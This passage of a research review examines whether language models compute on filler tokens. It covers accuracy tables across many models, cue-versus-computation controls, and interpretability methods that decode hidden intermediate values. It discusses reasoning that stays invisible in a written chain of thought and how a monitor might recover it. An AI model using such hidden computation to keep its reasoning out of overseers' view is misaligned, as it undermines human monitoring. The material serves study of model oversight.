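| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final explanation kept | 49.5 |
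| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5 |

The paper reports an average of 56.7 for the original model, but the model's four scores average 54.2. If 54.2 is right, the model trained on fully shuffled steps did slightly better than the original, not slightly worse. Small differences in the table mean little anyway, since one of the four test sets, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, and a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points. Removing 20% of words such as "wait" lowered the average more than removing half of them.

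Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps has little effect. Their results show that a model can learn from very inaccurate examples, but not that its own reasoning can be equally inaccurate. The model already knew arithmetic and could write correct numbers when it solved new problems.

The effect of random digits illustrates the difference. If 70% of the digits are random, the correct digit still appears in a given place with probability

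0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37,

while each of the nine wrong digits appears with probability 0.07. A model that has learned these probabilities perfectly and writes the most likely digit will therefore still write the correct one. If every digit is random, all ten are equally likely and the advantage disappears. This could explain why accuracy barely falls up to 70% and then collapses to 2.7%. Checking the numbers in the fine-tuned models' own traces would test the explanation directly.

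The original model also writes a solution before answering, but a shorter one, so the 12-point improvement is the benefit of learning to write long traces instead of short ones. Length alone didn't produce the improvement. After training on solutions with 67% of the steps deleted, the model wrote nine times as many tokens as the original and used words like "wait" 45 times as often, but averaged only 53.5%.

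The damage from deleted steps seems to conflict with *Dualformer* (2024), the maze solver that improved after training on search traces with parts removed. The amount removed varied between traces, and a control token in the prompt determines whether the model writes a search first or gives the path immediately. Its developers also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on mathematics problems to test whether dropping parts of traces works for ordinary language. Training on randomly varied gaps may teach a model which steps it can skip, whereas Li and colleagues removed steps from solutions that then continued as if those steps were still there. Stechly and colleagues point out that the Dualformer work didn't examine how the invalidity of its incomplete traces affects performance, so it doesn't show how much a trace's correctness matters.

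### Why swapped traces helped in mazes but not in arithmetic

The no-trace baselines probably explain part of the difference. The arithmetic model without traces had clearly learned its task and failed only when problems needed too many operations. The maze model without traces did badly even on new mazes of the kind it had trained on. Its training set had half a million different mazes, about a hundredth of the number of problems in the arithmetic study. If it never learned the task properly, even irrelevant traces could have taught a model something useful about the grid.

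Some direct evidence supports this. Swapped traces had no clear benefit in mazes for the pretrained Qwen3-8B, but that model was also much larger, and its baseline of 99.7% left almost no room for improvement. In question answering, the one large benefit from wrong traces came with a very weak baseline, Qwen's 3.4% on MARCO. A low baseline isn't sufficient, though. On arithmetic problems with ten operations, the model without traces scored 58.2%, which left plenty of room for improvement, and swapped traces still made it worse. Irrelevant text may help a model that hasn't learned the basic task, but it can't supply the missing serial steps to one that has.

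Trace length could also matter. A maze trace often runs to thousands of tokens, while an arithmetic trace has one short sentence for each quantity. If models use swapped traces as filler, the maze models had far more token positions to use for computation. Puduppully and colleagues tested a small part of this by matching each problem with a swapped trace that had the same number of operations. Accuracy was 81.4%, compared with 81.7% for randomly chosen traces, so matching the length to the problem's difficulty didn't help. Neither group trained arithmetic models on swapped traces as long as the maze traces.

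Puduppully and colleagues point to a difference in how the problems become harder. Unfamiliar mazes have a different layout on a grid of the same size, whereas harder arithmetic problems need more serial computation. This could explain why swapped traces held up on unfamiliar mazes and failed on longer calculations, but it doesn't explain the different results on familiar problems. Mazes that require longer searches would be a closer comparison to harder arithmetic. Stechly and colleagues gave such mazes to a model trained on correct traces of up to 3,500 tokens. Its accuracy fell from 67.8% on familiar lengths to 16.2% on searches of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% to 51.8%. They don't report results for a swapped model on this test.

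The form of the answer may be just as important. An arithmetic answer is a single number, so the network must finish the calculation before writing it, whereas a maze model can still do serial work while it writes the path. This difference doesn't explain why swapped traces beat the no-trace baseline, because the baseline model also wrote out the path. Neither study varied the form of the answer, which researchers could do by asking maze models only for the length of the shortest path, or by letting arithmetic models list every intermediate value as part of the answer.

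## Giving filler tokens to models that were not trained on them

Deployed models train on ordinary text and normally never learn to use filler. Researchers can still test it by adding a fixed string, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, after a question and making the model answer without written reasoning. Any gain must come from the added positions or from the string acting as a cue. Early tests found almost no gain. Since 2025, several groups have found clear gains in some large models on some tasks.

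### From no benefit to some benefit

Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that rows of dots did not help the model they tested. Lanham and colleagues got the same result in 2023 when they replaced a commercial model's reasoning with periods. In informal tests that year, filler tokens did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. GPT-4 improved by about 10 points on GSM8K, but not clearly on three other kinds of math problem.

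*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) credits Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, with overturning the view that filler tokens help only after training, for the largest models. He found that several Gemini and Claude models benefited from filler without such training. One test asked questions that require three linked facts, such as the capital of the country where a novel's author was born. Adding 300 filler tokens of numbers in order raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%.

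Filler can help much smaller models as well as very large ones. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that filler such as spaces, line breaks, periods and dashes raised the accuracy of open models by up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and ARC, which covers science. Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gained much less than the smaller ones, and the paper concludes that models already able to do a task benefit less from the extra computation.

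That conclusion may be right, but the filler could produce the same pattern by acting as a cue. A small model can lose points on a multiple-choice test because it doesn't answer in the expected form, and a few line breaks before the answer might correct this without any extra computation. The 12.4 points are also the best result from many combinations of model, filler and length. One kind of filler, the padding tokens that software normally uses to fill out short inputs, severely lowered accuracy in all but one of the models when more than 64 were used.

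### Thirteen models on two kinds of arithmetic

The widest comparison of large models is in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, by Baherwani and colleagues, who gave 13 models two sets of 1,000 problems. In one set, the task was to multiply two four-digit numbers. In the other, it was to evaluate nested expressions with five to seven operations and numbers from −99 to 99. A shorter example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % means the remainder after division.

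Each prompt contained ten solved examples. In the filler condition, the numbers from 1 to 100 came between the question and the answer, both in the examples and in the new problem. In the baseline condition, the examples had no filler. Where a model's interface allowed it, the researchers wrote the beginning of its reply, up to and including "Answer:", so the model could only finish it with a number. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for eleven of the models. An asterisk marks models whose interface did not allow this.

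| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | With filler | Multiplication, no filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6* | 61.7 | 91.7 | 65.7 | 72.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 | 14.1 | 77.0 | 82.7 |
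| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 | 22.8 | 92.0 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5.2* | 23.2 | 26.2 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5.5* | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

Most of these scores have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance. GLM-5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5-397B (not in the table) show no reliable gain on either task. GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve.

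No open model gained on nested arithmetic, although several gained on multiplication. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that filler helps only if a model can already solve some of the problems. That may explain why Qwen3-235B, with a baseline of 11%, gained nothing on this task. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek V3.2 also gained nothing, since its baseline of 34.5% was higher than that of Sonnet 4.5, which gained 8.7 points.

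Newer models did not always gain more from filler tokens. GLM-4.7 gained 4.3 points on multiplication, while its successor, GLM-5, scored 3 points lower with filler than without it.

### The 30-point gain for Opus 4.6

The paper's abstract reports improvements of up to 13 points, but its results include a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic. A selection effect probably inflates the larger figure. When told to answer immediately, some models write out their reasoning anyway, especially on harder problems. Baherwani and colleagues discard those responses because they no longer test filler. The remaining problems are easier on average, so accuracy rises even if filler does nothing.

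This effect was large for Opus 4.5, whose baseline accuracy was 45.8%. When the researchers asked it to write the counting tokens itself, it wrote out its reasoning in 61% of its responses. They discarded those responses, and it scored 67.4% on the rest. When they wrote the beginning of the reply for it, it almost never reasoned in words and scored 57.0%. About half of the apparent 22-point gain therefore came from discarding the harder problems.

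The problem is worse for Opus 4.6, whose interface doesn't allow this fix. The model wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its responses to the filler prompt. The reported standard error of 3.1 points implies that the 91.7% is based on only about 80 of the 1,000 problems. The baseline's standard error implies about 400, so the two figures also come from different selections of problems. In another setup, Opus 4.6 reasoned in only 68% of its responses and scored 80.8%. A selection effect would produce this pattern of a lower score when fewer problems are discarded. Filler may still help this model on nested arithmetic, but these figures don't show by how much.

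The 7.1-point gain for Opus 4.6 on multiplication is more credible, because its standard errors are consistent with the model having been tested on nearly all 1,000 problems. The 13 points in the abstract may be the gain for Opus 4.5 on nested arithmetic in a second controlled setup, where it scored 58.3%, 12.5 points above its baseline.

### Recalled facts and systems of equations

Brauer and colleagues found larger gains in open models on different tasks. They tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 on four kinds of problem. Three of these were adding a given number to a recalled one (the age at which Mozart died plus 93), adding two recalled numbers (the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon), and identifying a letter in a recalled name (the last letter of the capital of Haryana).

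The fourth, systems of equations, requires no recall. The prompt defines several variables with nonsense names, some of them irrelevant, and the model has to find the value of an expression. One problem includes bec = 50 and cad = 2 × bec − 21. To find 2 × cad − 29, the model has to calculate 100, then 79, then 158, then 129.

Each prompt included five solved examples, which contained filler if the new question did. The table shows the paper's best reported filler result for each case.

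| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled number plus a given one | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | DeepSeek V3 | 21.1 | 24.1 |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | Kimi K2 | 27.3 | 35.6 |
| Sum of two recalled numbers | Kimi K2.5 | 39 | 48 |
| Letter in a recalled name | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| Letter in a recalled name | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
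| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| System of equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18.4 | 36.4 |
| System of equations | Kimi K2.5 | 31 | 46 |

Picking the best of several fillers and lengths makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are. This can't explain the gains on systems of equations, where every length of filler gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 a statistically significant improvement. But even on these tasks, filler doesn't always help. Qwen 3 480B improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task and did not improve on addition.

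Filler can also change many individual answers even when the average gain is small. When DeepSeek V3 had to add two recalled numbers, counting filler changed 135 of its 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right. The overall gain was about three percentage points, so filler must also have changed many answers from right to wrong.

Filler can't add serial steps to such a chain of calculations, but DeepSeek V3's 60 or so layers may already be enough for four small ones. The model solved 31% of these problems with no filler. Extra positions could help it find the relevant variables among the irrelevant ones, or make each step more reliable.

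Both studies tested Kimi K2.5. Filler raised its score by 15 points on systems of equations but not at all on nested arithmetic, though both tasks involve a series of small calculations. The nested problems have more operations, include division and remainders, and were harder for the model even without filler. Whatever the reason, a model that gains nothing from filler on one task may still benefit from it on another.

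### When the model writes its own filler

In these tests, the researchers supplied the filler. Brauer and colleagues put it in the user's message, while Baherwani and colleagues put it in the model's reply. Filler helped in both places. The theory also predicts that filler helps equally no matter who writes it.

To test this, Brauer and colleagues asked Kimi K2.5 to write a fixed number of filler tokens before its answer and not to reason in words. It skipped the filler in 21% of 1,300 attempts, wrote the wrong amount in 7%, and reasoned in words in 1%. On the 927 attempts that followed the format, its accuracy on systems of equations was 28.7% with no filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens. Discarding the other attempts could have biased these figures, as it did for Opus 4.6, but the best result nearly matches the 46% the model reached when the researchers supplied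 the filler and discarded nothing.

Opus 4.5 also did about equally well whether it wrote the filler itself or was given it. On multiplication, it gained 10.2 points when it wrote the word "pause" repeatedly and 8.9 points when Baherwani and colleagues wrote it, a difference within the margin of error.

### Repeating the question

Greenblatt also found that repeating the question helps recent models. A repeated question isn't strictly filler, but it adds no new facts or intermediate results. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) independently tested repeating the whole prompt for Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models that were answering without reasoning. Repetition improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and lowered it in none.

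The paper's explanation is that a model can attend only to earlier text. In the equations problem above, the model processes bec = 50 before it reaches the question, so it can't yet take into account whether the question involves bec. When it processes the second copy, it can use the entire first copy at every line.

Filler after the question might help partly for the same reason, since each filler position also has access to the whole question. This fits London and Kanade's parity experiment, in which a small model without pause tokens improved greatly once each token could attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. If so, filler helps partly because it comes after all the information, and not just because it adds positions. Comparing repeated questions with filler of the same length on the same problems would help to separate these two effects, but Baherwani and colleagues did not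 test repetition.

Repeating the prompt made little or no difference when reasoning was switched on. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* notes that models trained by reinforcement learning often restate parts of the question at the start of their traces. A reasoning model may therefore already get the benefit of repetition from its own trace.

### Extra computation or a cue

The most informative control puts the filler before the question, where the network can't use the filler positions to work on the problem because it hasn't processed the problem yet. If filler helped just by making the prompt longer or stranger, its position shouldn't matter much.

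Baherwani and colleagues ran this control on Opus 4.5, using the word "pause" as filler. They also removed the sentence in the instructions that told the model to expect filler. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline without filler, in percentage points.

| Filler | Multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the question | +8.9 | +6.7 |
| After the question, not mentioned in the instructions | +9.0 | +5.9 |
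| Before the question | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| After the question, written by the model | +10.2 | +7.7 |

Filler before the question had no clear effect, and Brauer and colleagues also found no gain from it on their tasks. This favours the explanation that filler helps by allowing extra computation, but filler just before the answer could still act as a cue in a way that filler at the top of the prompt does not. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-235B kept its gain even when they stopped the filler positions from attending to the question, so that gain can't have come from working on the problem at those positions.

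The test without the mention of filler shows that Opus 4.5 wasn't just following an instruction to use it. But the solved examples still contained filler, so the model could have learned from them what to expect.

The effect of length also suggests that filler helps by giving the model more computation rather than by acting as a cue. Brauer and colleagues found that accuracy rose gradually as they added filler, then levelled off and eventually fell. DeepSeek V3 reached about 72% on its recall task with 100 to 500 filler tokens. A simple cue would probably have most of its effect after a few tokens. But a longer row of dots might be a stronger cue, so the gradual rise doesn't rule out that explanation.

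The evidence from scrambled filler is more ambiguous. Dots, numbers in order and the alphabet in order all helped DeepSeek V3 about equally. Numbers or letters in random order also helped, but the model scored about 10 points lower than with ordered filler. Scrambled filler provides as many positions as ordered filler, so the number of positions can't be all that matters. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the specific content of filler is unimportant as long as it isn't disruptive. Scrambled filler may be disruptive because the network uses part of its capacity to process the unpredictable sequence.

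Kimi K2.5's results fit this conclusion less well. In the test where it wrote its own filler, the gain from counting tokens was about 7 points larger than the gain from dots. Counting tokens might work better as labels for separate pieces of work, or 25 numbers might take up more token positions than 25 dots.

### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, the digits of pi, US states, animals and random characters. Almost all of them improved Opus 4.5's accuracy on both of its tasks, nested arithmetic and multiplication, and none lowered it. Counting worked best, and random tokens helped only on nested arithmetic. None of the 17 helped Qwen3-235B on nested arithmetic, but all of them helped it on a third task, counting the variables defined in a short piece of code.

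On multiplication, the effect on Qwen3-235B also depended on how many solved examples came first. The table shows the average change across all 17 kinds, with 100 filler tokens.

| Solved examples | Average change | Kinds that helped | Kinds that harmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | +0.9 | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | +1.6 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 | +0.8 | 12 | 5 |
| 20 | +0.1 | 9 | 8 |

With no examples in the prompt, the effects of different kinds of filler varied widely, and some kinds, such as random numbers, made answers worse. With five or ten examples, those same kinds were among the best. Extra computation alone doesn't easily explain this reversal, because a fixed filler string adds the same number of token positions however many examples come before it. A more plausible explanation is that unfamiliar filler disrupts a model's answers until the prompt includes examples of an answer following the filler.

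The average gain from filler was largest with two examples and nearly disappeared with twenty. Examples and filler may be partly interchangeable, as expected if both act as cues, or examples may raise the baseline and leave fewer problems for filler to fix. These gains are small compared with those of Opus 4.5.

The clearest case of filler acting as a cue is a harmful one. When the researchers ran Qwen3.5-397B on their own machines, it scored 90.6% on multiplication with ten examples and no filler, but about 0% after a list of animals, fruits or colours. The score fell because the model wrote very long responses instead of short answers, not because it had lost the ability to multiply. Fibonacci numbers raised its score by 1.5 points.

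The same model scored 99.3% without filler when a commercial service ran it on the same problems. So how a service runs a model can change its score by almost nine points, which is more than most of the gains from filler. Comparisons within one setup are still fair, but small differences between models mean little.

The controls make extra computation a better explanation than a cue for the gains in Opus 4.5, and in DeepSeek V3 on systems of equations. Those gains are large, and in both models they depend on the filler coming after the question. The gains in the Qwen models are small and change with the wording of the prompt, so a cue could explain much of them. Measuring a model's internal activity can test these explanations more directly than measuring its accuracy.

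### Filler compared with ordinary reasoning

Baherwani and colleagues say that the gain from filler is small compared with the gain from written reasoning on the same problems, but they don't give accuracy figures for written reasoning. The available results still set a lower limit on the share of its benefit that filler provides. If b is the baseline, f the accuracy with filler and t the accuracy with an ordinary trace, the share is

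(f − b) / (t − b) ≥ (f − b) / (100 − b),

because t can't be more than 100%. This assumes that the trace improves on the baseline.

| Model | Task | Gain from filler | Most a trace could add | Minimum share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | System of equations | 29.9 | 68.9 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Multiplication | 10.0 | 28.2 | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Nested arithmetic | 10.7 | 49.0 | 22% |
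| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nested arithmetic | 11.2 | 54.2 | 21% |
| Kimi K2 | Sum of two recalled numbers | 8.3 | 72.7 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Sum of two recalled numbers | 3.0 | 78.9 | 4% |

In the best cases, filler provides at least a third of the improvement a reasoning trace would, so calling its effect "small" understates it. In other cases, it may provide very little. If traces don't bring a model close to 100% accuracy, the true shares are higher.

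These shares depend on the difficulty of the problems, which the researchers chose so that models would solve some of them without reasoning. According to Baherwani and colleagues, most models can multiply three-digit numbers without a trace more than 90% of the time, but even the strongest models they considered cannot multiply five-digit numbers this way. They tested filler on four-digit problems. With a trace, a model can multiply longer numbers by writing down partial products. But filler did not help Qwen3.5-397B with problems it could almost never solve. When the researchers ran it themselves without filler, it solved 0.9% of the nested arithmetic problems with ten examples and none of the multiplication problems without examples, and none of the 17 kinds of filler made a difference in either case.

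## What the network computes at filler positions

Researchers can test whether a network works on the question at the filler positions by reading and changing the vectors there, at least in open models. Brauer and colleagues did this mainly with DeepSeek V3 and found intermediate values of the calculation at those positions. Baherwani and colleagues found a gain in Qwen3-235B that remained even when the filler had no access to the question.

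### Attention from the question to the answer

Brauer and colleagues measured how DeepSeek V3 distributes its attention on problems like "the age at which Mozart died plus 93". With or without filler, the position that produces the answer gives 70% to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples.

Without filler, the share of the answer position's attention that goes to the question peaks at 15.8%, at layer 40. With filler, that share falls to 3% or 4% at the same layer, while 10 filler tokens receive 13% and 100 receive 18%. The filler positions give 5% to 12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and later filler positions give about 20% to earlier ones. So there is a route from the question through the filler to the answer, and it partly replaces the direct one. But attention weights don't show what information travels along this route, and any text in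 that place would attract some attention.

### Reading the sum of two atomic numbers

Normally the network converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a vector from a middle layer. This can work because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a middle vector may already resemble the final one. If "74" comes out as the most likely number, the middle vector contains something the output stage would turn into 74.

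For example, a question might ask for the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, which is 74 + 6 = 80. The question is followed by the label "Filler:", ten dots and the label "Answer:". Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and position, and counted how often the top-ranked number exactly matched the value they were looking for. The table shows where each value was easiest to read in the 244 of 1,000 problems that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly.

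| Value | In the example | Position | Layer | Share of problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First atomic number | 74 | The "Filler:" label | 50 | 78.7% |
| Second atomic number | 6 | One of the dots | 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum | 80 | Where the model produces the answer | 59 | 88.5% |

The label is the same for every problem, so it is filler too. The first atomic number is also easy to read at the first few dots, and the second at dots later in the text. Both are easiest to read at almost the same layer, which suggests that the network retrieves the two facts in parallel and adds them a few layers further up. The layer where a value is easiest to read may not be the one that computes it, so the exact layer numbers mean little. Without filler, the sum still appears at the answer position when the model is right, but the two atomic numbers are fainter there and not clearly separated.

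When DeepSeek V3 gets the answer wrong, both atomic numbers are still readable but the sum is missing. This is partly inevitable at the answer position, because a model with the right sum in its last layer would usually have answered correctly. The filler positions are a fairer test. When Brauer and colleagues combined the readings from all the filler positions, the sum was among the top two numbers in 21.7% of correct cases and 2.0% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the figures were 11.2% and 0.7%. The two atomic numbers were easier to find in wrong cases, since the sum no longer took one of the top places. In wrong cases, the model usually seems to have recalled both numbers but failed to add them.

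On questions about capital cities, by contrast, DeepSeek V3 sometimes failed at the recall step. It had to give the last letter of a capital's name, and the name was readable in 58.3% of correct cases but only 47.9% of wrong ones.

### Transplanting filler between problems

A vector can contain a value that the network never uses. Researchers use activation patching to test whether the network uses it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the method as overwriting some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a vector from the run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" shifts the output towards "Paris", that vector carried information about the city.

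Brauer and colleagues used pairs of problems that added the same number to different recalled numbers. For example, the target problem could be Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the donor problem the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. The researchers replaced the target's cached keys and values at the filler positions with the donor's in every layer. The filler text is identical in both problems, so any relevant difference between their keys and values at those positions must come from the questions. The researchers then checked where the donor's answer ranked among all possible next tokens.

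| Problem | Dots | Rank before | Rank after | Model gives the donor's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled number plus a given one | 100 | 96 | 11 | 13% |
| System of equations | 100 | 236 | 15 | 6.4% |
| Two atomic numbers, first one differs | 50 | 88 | 18 | 7.4% |
| Two atomic numbers, second one differs | 50 | 90 | 32 | 2.8% |

The donor's answer usually becomes much more likely but doesn't become the model's top answer. The large changes in rank show that the model uses what is stored at the filler positions. The low rate of complete switches suggests that it also uses other information. The target's own question is still in the cache, and the model can calculate from it directly, as it does when there is no filler. When the model had originally solved the donor problem but not the target, the switch rate rose to 22%.

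A transplant can also just disrupt the calculation. On systems of equations, it changed the model's answer in 34.7% of pairs, mostly to a number other than the donor's answer. Such a mixture of two problems never occurs in normal use, so some disruption is unsurprising. The transplants therefore don't measure how much of the accuracy gain depends on the filler's content.

A more precise transplant tested whether the logit lens had found the right positions. With 50 dots, the lens had often decoded the first atomic number at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the change in rank seen with the whole filler region. Transplanting the other 41 moved the donor's answer up by only 12 places and never caused a switch. For the second atomic number, 16 positions accounted for 85% of the effect. This is strong evidence that the values the lens decodes are connected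 to the ones the network uses.

### Dots compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues also compared filler with written reasoning on systems of equations. In the earlier example with the variables bec and cad, the intermediate values are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. When DeepSeek V3 answers immediately, the lens shows these values at the answer position in roughly that order, with later values in higher layers.

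With 25 dots, the values appear in the same order across layers but are spread over many positions. In a written trace, each value appears just before the place where the model writes it. The dots seem to give the network more positions for its usual single-pass calculation rather than split it into written steps. This fits the theory, in which filler adds positions but no serial depth. Brauer and colleagues compared the patterns only by eye and on one task, so they don't claim to have shown that the two methods are different algorithms.

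### Recovering the values without knowing them

Someone monitoring a model's hidden calculations wouldn't know which values to look for. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that starts only from the vectors at filler positions. It applies the logit lens in the second half of the layers, then subtracts each token's average score across problems to remove tokens that appear regardless of the question. Finally, it adds up the scores and keeps the top 50 tokens.

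Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is given this list and guesses which number, pair of numbers or name the first model was using. Sonnet isn't given the question or the answer, but its instructions for addition problems include how many numbers to look for. The table covers only problems that the first model answered correctly. The middle column counts the cases where the value was among the top two numbers or words in the list, and the last column counts the cases where it was among Sonnet's first two guesses. A case with two atomic numbers counts only if both appear.

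| Task and model | Top two in the list | With Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recalled number plus a given one, DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 94.3% |
| Two atomic numbers, DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 82.3% |
| Two atomic numbers, Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 90.0% |
| Letter in a recalled name, DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter in a recalled name, Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 90.2% |
| System of equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% |

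When Sonnet received the list from a different problem, its accuracy fell to about 1%, so it wasn't succeeding by guessing common values. Two other controls used the atomic-number task. When all words were removed from the list, Sonnet did about as well as taking the top two numbers. When the words were kept but the two correct numbers were replaced by random ones, Sonnet still found both in 39.2% of cases for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2.

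The last control suggests that Sonnet sometimes works out values that are missing from the list, although Brauer and colleagues conclude that it chooses among values already there. Sonnet could infer 74 from a list that contains "tungsten" but not 74, and the network could have copied that word from the question without recalling the number. The figures with Sonnet therefore overstate how often the recalled numbers themselves are readable.

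Systems of equations avoid this problem because the variable names are nonsense and Sonnet adds almost nothing. The 82.1% is for the middle value, 79 in the example. Other steps were harder to find. The middle value was among the top five numbers in 95% of cases, the next value (158) in 86%, the answer in 65%, the first product (100) in 42% and the starting value (50) in 22%. The early steps may be harder to find partly because the procedure leaves out the first half of the layers.

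Reinforcement learning on written reasoning doesn't seem to hide this kind of calculation. Kimi K2.5 had such training, and when researchers switched off its written reasoning, both atomic numbers were among the top two in 80.6% of correct cases.

### Why one kind of filler works better than another

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* examines the internals of Qwen3-235B mostly by comparing two kinds of filler. The model had to count the variables in a piece of code, with ten solved examples in the prompt. A list of animals raised accuracy considerably, while Fibonacci numbers raised it only a little.

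In one test, Baherwani and colleagues ran the model with Fibonacci filler but replaced the vectors at all filler positions, at one chosen layer, with those from a run with animals. They measured the recovery,

(patched − Fibonacci) / (animals − Fibonacci),

where each term is an accuracy. A recovery of 1 means that the patch produced the whole advantage of animals.

| Patched layer | Recovery |
| --- | --- |
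| 0 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 1.11 |
| 30 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 60 | 0.40 |
| 70 | −0.13 |
| 80 | −0.07 |
| 90 | −0.06 |

Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the benefit arises in early layers, though they add that early vectors might only steer later computation. High recovery in the first layers is almost inevitable, because replacing all the filler vectors there is almost the same as replacing the filler text. The later decline is more informative, because it suggests that the answer position no longer depends on the filler positions after about layer 70 of 94. Patching only one position had no useful effect, so the advantage depends on many positions together. The patches changed the kind of filler but not the question, so unlike Brauer and colleagues' transplants, they can't show whether the network uses information about the question stored at the filler positions.

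The order of the filler also matters. Fifty animal tokens followed by fifty Fibonacci tokens gave most of the benefit of animal tokens alone, but the reverse order did worse than Fibonacci tokens alone. The network processes later filler in the context of earlier filler, so the earlier tokens may influence how it treats the rest. This could happen whether the filler acts as a cue or as a place to compute.

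The best evidence that this model processes the question at filler positions comes from linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's vectors. These probes predicted the correct answer from the average vector over the filler, with chance at 20%. At layer 75, their accuracy was 70.0% with animals as filler and 54.7% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56.0% in a run without filler. The vectors must therefore contain information about the question, but the network might not use it.

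### A gain without access to the question

By contrast, Baherwani and colleagues found that filler could improve multiplication without access to the question. With no solved examples, counting tokens used as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%. When they blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, accuracy was still 60.7%. The blocked positions had no information about the numbers in the question, so they couldn't have done any of the multiplication.

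In a separate set of runs, the researchers blocked only the filler tokens' attention to the question. Accuracy was 42.1% without filler, 50.4% with ordinary filler and 49.5% with blocked filler. Nearly all of the gain remained in both this test and the other one, though the paper doesn't explain why the baseline is 15 points lower here. Blocking the filler tokens from attending to one another reduced accuracy slightly more, from 50.8% to 48.1%, but this small difference could be chance.

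*Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this could happen. The researchers put a row of slashes before the question, so the network couldn't process the question at those positions, and tested six models on two sets of mathematics problems. Average accuracy rose for every model on both sets, by 0.3 to 2.6 points on MATH-500 and 0.2 to 5.2 points on AIME 2024. The larger gains on AIME are less certain because that set is small.

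Their explanation starts from the fact that attention weights must sum to one. The slashes take a little weight away from the real words, and because the slashes are nearly identical, they all push the result in about the same direction. At each word, the output of attention becomes approximately

new output = λ × old output + shift,

where λ is less than one. Shi and colleagues trace the effect mainly to the first layer, where fewer values in the feedforward network then stay close to zero. They got similar improvements without any slashes by moving near-zero values outward directly. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, since two changes can both raise accuracy for different reasons.

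The same kind of shift could affect the answer position when filler comes after the question, so it might explain Qwen's gain on multiplication, but nobody has tested this. The shift is less likely to explain the larger gains in DeepSeek V3 and Claude Opus 4.5, because filler before the question had no clear effect on those models.

### How far the results extend

At least part of DeepSeek V3's gain on recalled facts and systems of equations very probably comes from work on the question at the filler positions. The intermediate values are present there, and replacing them shifts the answer in a predictable direction. The size of that part is unknown, and Brauer and colleagues didn't run the masking test that would help measure it. If preventing the filler positions from attending to the question removed DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on systems of equations, work at those positions would account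 for nearly all of that gain. Kimi K2 shows similar values under the lens, but they didn't report any tests that replaced them.

For Qwen3-235B, the gain on multiplication without examples does not come from working on the question at the filler positions. The gain on counting variables might, but the evidence comes from probes, with no test of whether the network uses the information they detect.

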